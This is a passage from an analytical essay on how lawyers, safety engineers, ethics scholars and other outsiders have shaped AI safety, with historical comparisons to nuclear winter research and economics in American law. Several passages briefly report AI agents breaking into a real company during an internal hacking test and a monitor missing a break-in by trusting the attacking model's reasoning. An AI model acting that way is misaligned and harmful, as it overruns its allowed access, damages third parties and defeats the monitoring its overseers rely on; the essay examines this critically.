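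Existing legal duties can also push developers away from caution. In September 2026, plaintiffs in an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, and claimed that this could harm the companies' paying customers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If courts accepted that theory, companies that wanted to pause together might need the government's permission.

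Neither of the November suits has led to a reported ruling. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that states have a political opening, and even a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Congress may act after the midterm elections, in which Democrats who want more regulation won control. A federal law could strengthen the states' position or override their statutes.

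### What lawyers have changed

Legislators extended the definition of harm to smaller disasters but added few new kinds of harm. California's suit would change the definition more, because the state treats a break-in at one company as a serious public wrong, whatever it suggests about future models, and blames management as much as the technology.

The effect on access to evidence could be even larger. METR had to investigate the break-in on OpenAI's terms, but a state can use a subpoena to compel evidence without the company's consent. If the case goes ahead, lawyers will be able to question employees under oath and ask a judge to penalise the company if it withholds documents. However, Bonta's complaint suggests that OpenAI has so far been slow to hand over its records.

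Lawyers and legislators have achieved more on remedies than the experts who entered the field before them, because some duties now carry penalties. In the United States, though, those duties are mostly to publish a plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Legal scholars deserve only part of the credit, because AI safety advocates promoted the first California bill, developers supplied the idea of a framework, and legislators rejected the duty of care that tort lawyers would have recognised.

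The American statutes are a form of absorption assisted by the state, because developers accepted outside enforcement of their own policies but kept control of what the policies contain. Europe's law gives the Commission the final say over releases in the European market, if the Commission is willing to use that power. In California, a judge who granted either injunction would have more power over the training of new models than any biologist or security engineer has had. The companies would probably appeal at once and ask to continue their work until a higher court decided.

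## Safety engineers and AI ethics scholars

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risk. Engineers who build reactors and aircraft have written more demanding documents of this kind for decades, and in 2024 AI developers began to use those engineers' vocabulary. By contrast, AI ethics scholars, who study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, seldom work with AI safety researchers, even though the two groups study many of the same systems and publish at many of the same conferences.

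### How a safety case works

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Engineers define the system and where it will operate, list its hazards, and estimate the risk of each, meaning how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. They then try to design each hazard out or, if they can't, make the harm less likely or less severe. They call the remaining danger the residual risk, and somebody has to take responsibility for accepting it.

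One hazard of a hospital painkiller pump is an overdose if a nurse types 50 instead of 5. The designers could eliminate this hazard by making the drug cartridge too small to hold a dangerous dose. If patients need larger cartridges, the pump could reject unusual doses, which makes an overdose less likely, and sound an alarm when a patient's breathing slows, which makes an overdose less deadly.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI lists three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links them. For an infusion pump, the claim might be that ordinary typing errors will not kill a patient on a supervised ward. A test with 10,000 simulated errors would be evidence. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that the simulated errors resemble the ones tired nurses make.

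Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. It later spread to offshore oil platforms, military aircraft, cars and health care. Engineers are supposed to start the document with the first design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. They call a case written only to approve a finished product "paper safety".

Many industries also set numerical targets. A safety integrity level, for example, limits how often a protective system may fail when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a table in which the limit is one time in ten at level 1 and one time in 10,000 at level 4.

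### How the idea reached AI developers

By August 2024, two frontier developers had included a version of the safety case in their policies. Anthropic's plans for more dangerous models mentioned "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its safeguards. That October, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommended the method to both companies and regulators, noting that aviation and nuclear power already used it.

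The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence. In August 2024 it wrote that the models of the time were too weak to escape human control irreversibly, so developers could rely on tests showing what a model was unable to do. It thought nobody yet knew enough to write a full safety case for much more capable models, so it planned to publish "sketches" instead, setting out the arguments and evidence that a particular safety method would need. In November it published *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, an outline for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

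The method brought few safety engineers into the field. AISI worked on the sketches with Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, all already in the field, and with two AI laboratories it did not name. It was also "talking with" researchers in system safety, but it started its hiring with machine-learning scientists.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In 2022 she and four OpenAI researchers published a hazard analysis of code-writing models. In 2025 she and Sarah Myers West accused AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that developers used the established terms of safety engineering without applying the standards behind them.

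In safety engineering, somebody first decides how much risk is acceptable, such as how many overdoses a hospital pump may cause, and the safety case then has to show that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework gets this order wrong. It described a target "based on a safety case", which they say confuses the argument with the standard it has to meet.

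They also deny that anyone can show a general-purpose model to be safe in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles as a class. A model's score on a set of puzzles is therefore weak evidence of whether an army can rely on it to choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West think red-teaming is a poor substitute for methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

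Their most important complaint is that AI developers both measure the risk and decide how much of it is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis, thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and the public, through its institutions, should decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military use, because an official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that a system has met military standards.

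The events of July 2026 count both for and against Khlaaf and Myers West. They had dismissed much of the concern about models acting on their own as speculation, and then OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. But the two had also insisted that safety depends on the whole system and its setting, and a conventional hazard analysis of a hacking test would have listed an open internet connection near the top.

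Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, reach similar conclusions in a friendlier tone. They point out that AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft maker, by contrast, argues that a plane is safe because of choices made throughout its design, and crash-free tests are only part of the argument. They also criticize the cyber template for supporting one of its claims with evidence but omitting the argument that should connect the two.

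Some AI safety researchers dislike safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that engineers have long worried about the same problem, which they call "paper safety".

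### Whether missing failure data is an excuse

Developers and their allies can reply that frontier models have no record of failures for engineers to work from. AISI cited a "lack of established theory and practice" in 2024. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) traces the methods of aviation, nuclear power and similar industries to decades of operation and accidents.

To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. Those uses also have to resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange if a model can recognise a test. The developer may also replace the model before anyone has collected enough data.

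Britain's nuclear engineers did not have decades of accidents to learn from either, since the industry adopted safety cases only nine years after the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened. But engineers can estimate the chance of a rare disaster from the failure rates of ordinary parts. If a pump fails one time in 1,000 and an independent backup does the same, both will fail together about one time in a million. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and the safeguards around it may not be independent. For example, Anthropic's monitor missed most of a break-in because it accepted the attacking model's own reasoning.

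The reply is therefore convincing about quantitative methods, and Feakins and colleagues accept that many of these will probably not transfer to frontier AI. But it does not excuse developers from practices that need no accident statistics, such as stating before testing how much risk would be acceptable, letting somebody else set that limit, and recording why they made each design choice. In most hazardous industries, being unable to estimate a risk would be a reason to delay a product.

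Extinction raises a separate difficulty because, if risk combines probability with severity, even a tiny chance of an unlimited loss seems to outweigh everything else. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. But almost no precaution that measurably reduced the chance of extinction would cost too much by that standard, so somebody would still have to choose a limit.

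Safety engineers have changed little about how the field defines harm. One influential proposal for AI safety cases covers only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, whereas a safety engineer would also count a single death. Engineers have had more influence on how the field uses evidence, because a developer that writes a safety case has to explain why its test results support its conclusion. Safety cases are still a largely voluntary remedy, and the developer writes the case, judges it and accepts the residual risk on everyone else's behalf. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors review companies' safety cases together with the raw test results, which would matter most if an auditor could stop a release. The field has adopted safety engineers' terms and part of their method but has brought in few of the engineers.

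### The distance between safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed these to 6,442 by matching them against lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and checking the matches with a language model. They scored each paper and author based on the terms, and linked coauthors.

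Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group. If five out of ten collaborations join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers and two join one of each, homophily is eight out of ten, or 80 per cent. Each group's figure is lower because the two mixed collaborations count towards both groups' totals. Safety researchers take part in seven collaborations, five of them within the group (71 per cent), and ethics researchers take part in five, three of them within the group (60 per cent).

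Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. If the groups were equal in size and everyone chose partners at random, about half of collaborations would stay within a group.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, the chain from Ana to Carla runs through Ben. In their summary, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections between the groups to 5 per cent of papers. Their detailed results are for authors instead, and the best-connected 5 per cent of authors appear on 88.1 per cent of the chains. To check whether the divide explained such figures, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random without changing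 the network.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety and ethics researchers linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The figure of more than 85 per cent is therefore much less striking than it sounds. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, and the few in this network would do so almost as much even if the labels meant nothing. The homophily result and the last row of the table are better evidence of a divide.

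Even that evidence depends on how Roytburg and Miller classified people. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both lists. The three homophily figures are related exactly as in the two-group example above, so the calculation must have either assigned these mixed authors to one side or left them out. The divide may therefore be narrower than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

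The "safety" label is also very broad. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro compared Roytburg and Miller's study with their own, using a narrow definition close to that of the frontier safety frameworks. Only 27 per cent of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety met this definition. Most of the others concerned the reliability of ordinary models or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller's study is therefore better evidence about technical researchers as a whole than about the community that worries about extinction.

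That community publishes much of its work on forums and company websites, which the study leaves out. Even among the 2,182 conference papers that met their narrow definition, Silva and Oduro found only 28 that were mainly about controlling models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The study also covers no law or biosecurity conferences, so it cannot show whether scholars in those fields are any better connected. People who never write together may still read one another's work.

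### Why each side keeps its distance

Many ethics scholars believe that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Its proponents fear that justice will always have to wait until somebody has dealt with a future catastrophe.

Publication figures only partly support the claim that AI safety draws attention away from AI ethics. Silva and Oduro found that safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when it overtook ethics. But ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, so safety did not grow at its expense. The claim is stronger for official attention, since the British government removed bias from the remit of its AI institute but kept catastrophic misuse.

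Some ethics scholars also object to being associated with the AI safety movement. Silva and Oduro endorse Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that much of the movement descends intellectually from eugenics. They also anticipate what field theory calls absorption, and warn against reading their findings as a case for bringing research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms.

One practical objection from safety researchers is that engineers can find it hard to turn a call for justice or inclusion into a change to a model, whereas they can test whether a model follows a rule against helping to build a weapon. Others argue that existential risks should take priority. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton has called machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence"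 a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

Tegmark's remark is true of a world without people, but how to divide a budget now depends on how likely extinction is and how much the next researcher could reduce the danger. The practical objection is weaker than it looks, since ethics researchers have published many technical methods for measuring bias. NVIDIA's risk framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, which shows that a company can write a rule of this kind.

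### The case for a broader AI safety

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that the field need not choose between extinction and other risks, because AI safety research has always covered more than extinction. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a model fail in ordinary use. Others covered attacks on models, poor monitoring and robots that explore unsafely. Only a few discussed existential risk directly.

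"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that AI safety belongs to the older tradition of making technology safe, which includes safety work in aviation and medicine. The paper identifies three drawbacks of defining AI safety by existential risk: researchers with other motives may feel excluded, the public may think the field is only about extreme scenarios, and people who doubt those scenarios may resist safety measures altogether. It still supports continued research on existential risk.

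Their method was likely to produce a broad result because they searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data. They also left out the forums where much alignment research appears, and their search ended in November 2023. The review shows how much research could reasonably be called AI safety, but not that its authors belong to one field in the sociological sense, since a specialist in noisy labels may never have taken notice of an alignment researcher.

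The proposal is still useful. Like Harding and Kirk-Giannini's criticism of the field's narrow working concept of safety, it would give safety engineers and ethics scholars grounds to count themselves as part of the field even if they don't fear extinction. It would also let developers call more of their work safety, including work they would have done anyway to make their products reliable.

### Why research on people is hard to place

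Trials with human volunteers have become prominent in biosecurity, but they are rare elsewhere in AI safety. Silva and Oduro found human studies in 1.1 per cent of safety papers, compared with 10.5 per cent of ethics papers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why. They recruited mainly through a conference that brings the safety and ethics communities together.

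Researchers in every discipline thought they should use human studies more than they did. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon an experiment that would have cost $300,000. Another said a typical computational paper cost less than $1,000 and described a colleague who wanted to go back to benchmarks because they took only a few months.

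Other obstacles had more to do with status. Technical researchers valued human studies less than social researchers did, and collaborated less with other disciplines. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". An interviewee said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence".

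Some of the doubts were reasonable. Several interviewees had seen badly designed trials, and developers can update a model before a slow study of it is finished. Respondents also thought human methods had less of an advantage for distant risks than for current ones, which makes sense because researchers can't study human extinction in a trial.

Many researchers made an exception for uplift trials, which produce a number that a developer can compare with a threshold. The field seems more willing to accept human subjects in studies of what a model can do than in studies of how it affects people. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers include a few human subjects to make a study look valid. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about human research, so they probably liked it more than their colleagues did, and resistance in the wider field may be stronger.

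Ethics scholars have barely changed which harms frontier developers treat as central. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, but most other developers' frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. Studies of affected people and audits of working systems, the evidence that ethics scholars rely on most, remain marginal in safety research. Ethics scholars have won few binding remedies for frontier models and no say over releases.

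AI ethics scholars have their own posts, conferences and standards, so they are mostly separate from safety engineers. The two groups still overlap, because two-thirds of ethics papers appear at general AI conferences, and about half of the repeat authors in Roytburg and Miller's data had used terms from both the safety and ethics lists. The ethics scholars were also never quite newcomers, since fairness researchers had a dedicated conference before alignment researchers did.

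### AI as a normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have challenged the dominant framing more directly. They had already argued that safety is not a property of a model, and in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they argued that AI, like electricity and the internet, could change the world gradually. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly in hospitals and other risky settings for similar reasons, which would give people time to keep control through audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

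They regarded catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They wanted governments to build resilience (a society's ability to absorb harm and recover) rather than try to keep powerful models in a few hands.

People worried about rapid AI progress took the essay seriously. One of them was Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI takes over its own development. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), he replied that people were already adopting AI quickly, including in sensitive professions. That November, members of the two camps published a list of points they agreed on. They accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that a system able to do that would not be normal if it arrived soon. The remaining dispute was mainly about whether and when such a system would exist, and how quickly it would change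 the world.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, another computer scientist (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to transform society and people who defend things as they are. They concede that AI is transformative, expect rapid improvement to continue and treat the automation of AI research as a serious possibility.

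They still dispute that automated research must lead to superintelligence. In their view, how fast people and organisations change will matter more than how fast models improve. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable results, such as mathematical proofs, and open-ended tasks. They want to reform institutions and consider resilience the most neglected defence.

The cyber results of 2026 fit the idea of a chasm, because a program can easily check whether an attack has worked. They also show that AI can do serious harm through checkable tasks alone. The argument from slow adoption doesn't cover harm that happens before adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to use them. Kapoor and his co-authors might reply that ordinary controls would have stopped the agents. That is probably true, but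 OpenAI, a leading developer, did not have those controls in place.

In Fligstein and McAdam's terms, these computer scientists are challengers rather than outside entrants. They have not displaced catastrophe as the harm developers plan for, or persuaded developers to give evidence from everyday use as much weight as tests of a model's abilities. Resilience has gained support as a remedy, but biosecurity specialists promoted it too, so it is hard to know whom to credit. The computer scientists have not gained a say in which models companies release.

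## Outsiders in other fields: nuclear winter, and economics in American law

Most of the groups described so far entered AI safety within the past ten years, so it is too early to know how far they will change it. Two older episodes can be followed over a longer period. In 1983, atmospheric and planetary scientists told nuclear strategists that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet, but the strategists largely continued as before. Economists, who had begun to enter American law a generation earlier, had far more influence, particularly in antitrust, the law on monopolies and mergers. A statistical study of life scientists adds a comparison group, which neither history can provide.

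### Smoke from burning cities

Nuclear strategists had long focused on blast and radiation. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from fires started by nuclear explosions could block sunlight. In *Nuclear Winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) made the first estimate of how much this would cool the planet. The five authors, who included the astronomer Carl Sagan, had studied dust on Mars, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. According to Burr's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a collection of government documents with commentary, only Richard Turco had worked on the effects of nuclear weapons.

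Turco and colleagues assumed a particular nuclear war, then estimated how much would burn, how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay up. Black smoke high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight, so the air around it warms while the ground below cools. Height matters because rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere.

The main war that Turco and colleagues simulated had about 10,400 nuclear explosions with a combined force of 5,000 megatons, less than half of the world's arsenal at the time. Its fires produced more than 200 million tonnes of smoke. In many of their simulated wars, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25°C.

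These figures came from a very simple model. Turco and colleagues treated the whole hemisphere as a single column of air, so they had to spread the smoke evenly from the start. They also left out the oceans, which store heat and would keep coasts warmer. They acknowledged that this omission exaggerated the cooling.

Scientists soon built three-dimensional models. MacCracken (1985) reviewed the results in *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War* and found that the average cooling over land was well below the 1983 maximum, though the middle of continents cooled about as much as before. Michael MacCracken worked at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons. His own simulations, with 150 million tonnes of smoke, produced sharp drops in summer temperature but no long freeze.

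The amount of smoke was even harder to settle. MacCracken thought less than about 50 million tonnes would mainly cause regional cooling, and more than 300 million could darken and chill much of both hemispheres. Between those figures, the result depended on details such as the season and the height of the smoke. Defence researchers then found that fires outside cities would produce between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than Turco and colleagues had assumed. But forests accounted for only about 80 million tonnes of the original estimate, and the remaining 120 million or more was still in the uncertain range.

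In 1990 the original authors reported that later work had confirmed the basic physics. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) leaves the size of the effect open. Its committee, which did no modelling of its own, found major uncertainty about what would burn in a modern city and how high the soot would rise. The outsiders had therefore identified a real danger, but its severity remains uncertain.

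### What the Pentagon did with the finding

Pentagon experts had never considered the possibility of nuclear winter. An adviser to Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said that his department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having missed it.

Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess what nuclear winter meant for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that a major war could cool the northern mid-latitudes but said that nobody could predict by how much. He concluded that existing policy was "fundamentally sound" and used the danger to support programmes he already favoured. He argued that newer weapons, which were more accurate and less powerful, would do less unwanted damage, and that missile defences would destroy warheads before they could start fires.

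The report was 17 pages long. William Cohen, the Republican senator who had asked for it, complained that this was too short for a proper evaluation, and the president's science adviser called the report "mostly mush". Burr also reports that a government committee considered spending $50 million on research over five years, but for 1986 the agencies added only $2 million to the $3.5 million they had already planned.

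Some people working for the defence establishment took the implications more seriously. Jeremiah Gertler of RAND suggested avoiding cities that would burn easily, using less powerful weapons and estimating the harm to the United States before each strike. The consulting firm Palomar warned the Pentagon that moving people from cities to the countryside might not improve their long-term chances of survival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. These were potential allies for the outsiders, but they were advisers with no power over war plans.

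The physicist Harold Brode came closest to changing those plans. Turco and colleagues had drawn on his work, though he was more interested in how much of a city would burn than in the climate. By the late 1980s he had models of fire damage that planners could have used when choosing targets. Military officials rejected the models, partly because of the cost but mainly because planners could already reach the destruction their orders required by counting blast alone. Brode had warned that leaving out fire could lead planners to prepare much larger attacks than they needed.

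Officials began to cut the number of weapons in American war plans in the late 1980s. Burr connects the cuts to a reform of targeting and does not credit nuclear winter. The Cold War was also ending, which would have been reason enough to make them.

The scientists had much more effect on public debate. Sagan, who was famous for the television series *Cosmos*, called for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size (Sagan, 1983). The group presented its findings at a conference before the journal article came out. In Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), one of the people involved guessed that the timing had helped, because reporters had just come back from the American invasion of Grenada and needed another story. By February 1985 President Reagan was talking about nuclear winter at a press conference. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the research had spurred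 him to act, though he also had economic reasons to want disarmament.

Publicity also had a downside. Some members of the Reagan administration dismissed the theory as a political argument for arms control. Even George Rathjens, an arms control supporter at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the scientists had published too soon.

By the four tests used for AI safety, the scientists changed the definition of harm, at least in public, and made climate models part of the evidence. They did not change the remedies or who had the final say. Weinberger's report is a clear example of absorption, because he accepted the danger and presented his own programmes as the answer.

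Scientists have since split along institutional lines. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) writes that university scientists expect severe cooling, that weapons laboratory scientists doubt it, and that the laboratories do not collaborate with the universities. Ross attributes much of the disagreement to the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons. That is probably part of the explanation, but weapons laboratory scientists were evidently able to reach an unwelcome conclusion in August 1983, when an internal Livermore study found that a large war could cool continents by up to 30°C. A United Nations panel expects to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

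### How economics entered American law

In the 1960s, American courts often treated the growth of large companies as a harm in itself and tried to protect small businesses from them. A group of economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago thought judges should ask mainly whether a business practice hurt consumers by raising prices or reducing output. On that view, a merger that put small shops out of business could be good for the public if it made groceries cheaper.

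The group had an early base at Chicago's law school, where the economist Aaron Director joined the faculty in 1946. The Volker Fund, a free-market foundation, helped to pay for his post. He taught antitrust to law students, including the future judge Robert Bork. The John M. Olin Foundation later paid for law and economics programmes at Chicago, Harvard, Stanford and Yale. The foundations made economics in law a career, as one funder later did for work on catastrophic risk in biosecurity.

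In 1977 the Supreme Court had to decide whether Sylvania, a television maker, could restrict where its dealers sold its sets. Ten years earlier the court had treated many such restrictions as automatically illegal. Now it told judges to look at the restrictions' economic effects, since a dealer protected from nearby rivals might compete harder against other brands. In 1979 the court quoted Bork's view that Congress had designed antitrust law to protect consumer welfare.

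Reagan then appointed members of the movement to public office. William Baxter, a Stanford law professor, became head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in 1981 and rewrote its merger guidelines the next year. Between 1981 and 1985, Reagan also made Bork, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook appeals court judges.

In antitrust, the economic framing displaced the older one. The accepted harm, evidence and remedies all changed, and supporters of the new framing decided cases. But the change took more than 30 years, and by then its best-known advocates were lawyers such as Bork and Posner, who could argue for ideas from outside the law as members of the profession they wanted to change.

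### Judges before and after a course

Henry Manne, a law professor, brought economics directly to judges. His Economics Institute for Federal Judges began in 1976 and ran courses lasting two or three weeks. By 1990 it had trained 40 per cent of the federal judiciary, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, according to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*. The Sylvania decision came only a year after the institute began, so the courses probably spread a change that was already under way.

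Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured the courses' effects by combining attendance records with the published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. The Intercept (2018) puts the number of appeals cases at 380,000. Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, because judges who attended might have differed all along from those who did not. They also allowed for changes that affected every judge in the same circuit, or regional appeals court, in the same year.

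After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher sentences. Once a 2005 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Booker*, had given judges more freedom in sentencing, those who had taken the course gave sentences 20 per cent longer, a difference of ten months, according to an early version of the study (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2017). The 2022 version also listed more lenient antitrust rulings among the effects, but the summary of the published article does not. The evidence that the courses changed antitrust rulings therefore looks weaker than the evidence on regulation.

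One objection to the causal claim is that judges chose to apply. Ash and colleagues answer that the course was popular with judges of every background, often had more applicants than places and admitted people in the order they applied. This made it harder for the organisers to pick sympathetic judges, but judges still decided when to apply. A judge who was already losing patience with regulators might have applied that year because of it.

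The timing of the change helps to answer this. Ash and colleagues found a "sharp and sudden" rise in votes against labour and environmental agencies after judges attended the course. If the judges had already been gradually changing their minds, their votes should have begun to shift before they attended. Ash and colleagues also checked their results against characteristics that predicted when judges attended. These are good reasons to think the course had some effect, though they don't rule out that some judges changed their minds at about the time they applied.

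The sentencing figure is less secure. The courses in the study ended in 1999, six years before *Booker*, so the ten-month gap comes from comparing judges who had attended with judges who had not. The two groups might have used their new freedom differently even without the course.

A different problem would make the estimates too small. In the 2017 version, judges who sat with course graduates began to use more economic language, which suggests that the comparison group had picked up some of the same ideas.

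Manne denied that his institute directly affected how judges decided cases, though he had an obvious reason to deny it. Ash and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that economics persuaded judges because it is a rigorous social science. The judges also spent weeks with the lecturers and one another, which may have helped persuade them, and no similar course in another subject exists for comparison.

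### Why the economists did better

The climate scientists and the Chicago economists had very different resources. The quality of their arguments does not explain the different outcomes, since strategists largely conceded that the climate scientists might be right, and many economists dispute the Chicago view of monopoly.

| | Nuclear winter | Economics in law |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A few million dollars a year, much of it from the defence and energy departments | Private foundations, over several decades |
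| Posts | In universities and civilian agencies, but not in war planning | In law schools, the Justice Department and the courts |
| Training | No part in training war planners | Law students, and almost half of federal judges |
| The state | The Defense Department was itself the incumbent | Reagan appointed leading supporters |

The economists' greatest advantage may have been their control of training, because teachers can change how students approach cases that nobody has thought of yet, while an author has to win each argument separately. The climate scientists had no comparable access to the officers who chose targets, and much of what those officers did was secret.

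Both cases fit Fligstein and McAdam's point about the attitude of the state, but in each case the state was more than one actor. Congress wanted a serious study of nuclear winter, but the Pentagon, which wrote the report, did not. Judges hold their posts for life and could adopt an economic argument without approval from a president or an agency.

### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what newcomers to a field do when one of its leading scientists dies. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths triumph because their opponents eventually die. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

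They then used a database of medical research to find articles on the same topics as each scientist's recent papers, which gave them 3,076 small subfields. For comparison, they picked papers with similar numbers of authors and citations, published in the same journals and years by living scientists of similar age, and built 31,142 subfields around those papers. Publishing in the two sets had followed similar trends before the deaths.

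After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written about 11 per cent of the papers, so in a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100, they wrote about two fewer and other scientists wrote nearly eight more. Azoulay and colleagues estimate the overall increase at about 5 per cent, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

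The extra papers came mainly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the dead scientist's established rivals. They were also unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most cited 1 per cent in medicine rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited ones hardly changed.

The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's usual questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers overturned the subfield's accepted views. In the terms used for AI safety, the newcomers changed the evidence more than the definition of the problem, even when the leading incumbent was gone.

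Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous figure, not because eminent scientists had used their power to exclude them. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 scientists sat on the government panels that award grants, and only three edited journals. Entry rose by about 13 per cent after the deaths of the more cited half of the scientists, compared with 4 per cent for the rest.

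Former collaborators may also have kept newcomers out. In the subfields of the most eminent scientists, entry rose by 14 per cent where few of the collaborators had served on grant panels, but did not clearly rise where many had. Entry also rose less in close-knit subfields, though that difference could be due to chance. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because subfields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways.

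Azoulay and colleagues studied American life science, where a small team can often start work with an ordinary grant. They expect insiders to have an advantage where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. Frontier AI is closer to that case because its computing costs are enormous.

### What famous cases leave out

Nuclear winter and law and economics can't show how often outsiders succeed. If outsiders try to reframe 100 fields and succeed in five, and historians write about all five successes but only five of the 95 failures, the success rate will look like 50 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Nuclear winter is a well-known disappointment, but people remember it partly because Sagan was a television star. Less famous scientists who failed to change a policy are mostly forgotten.

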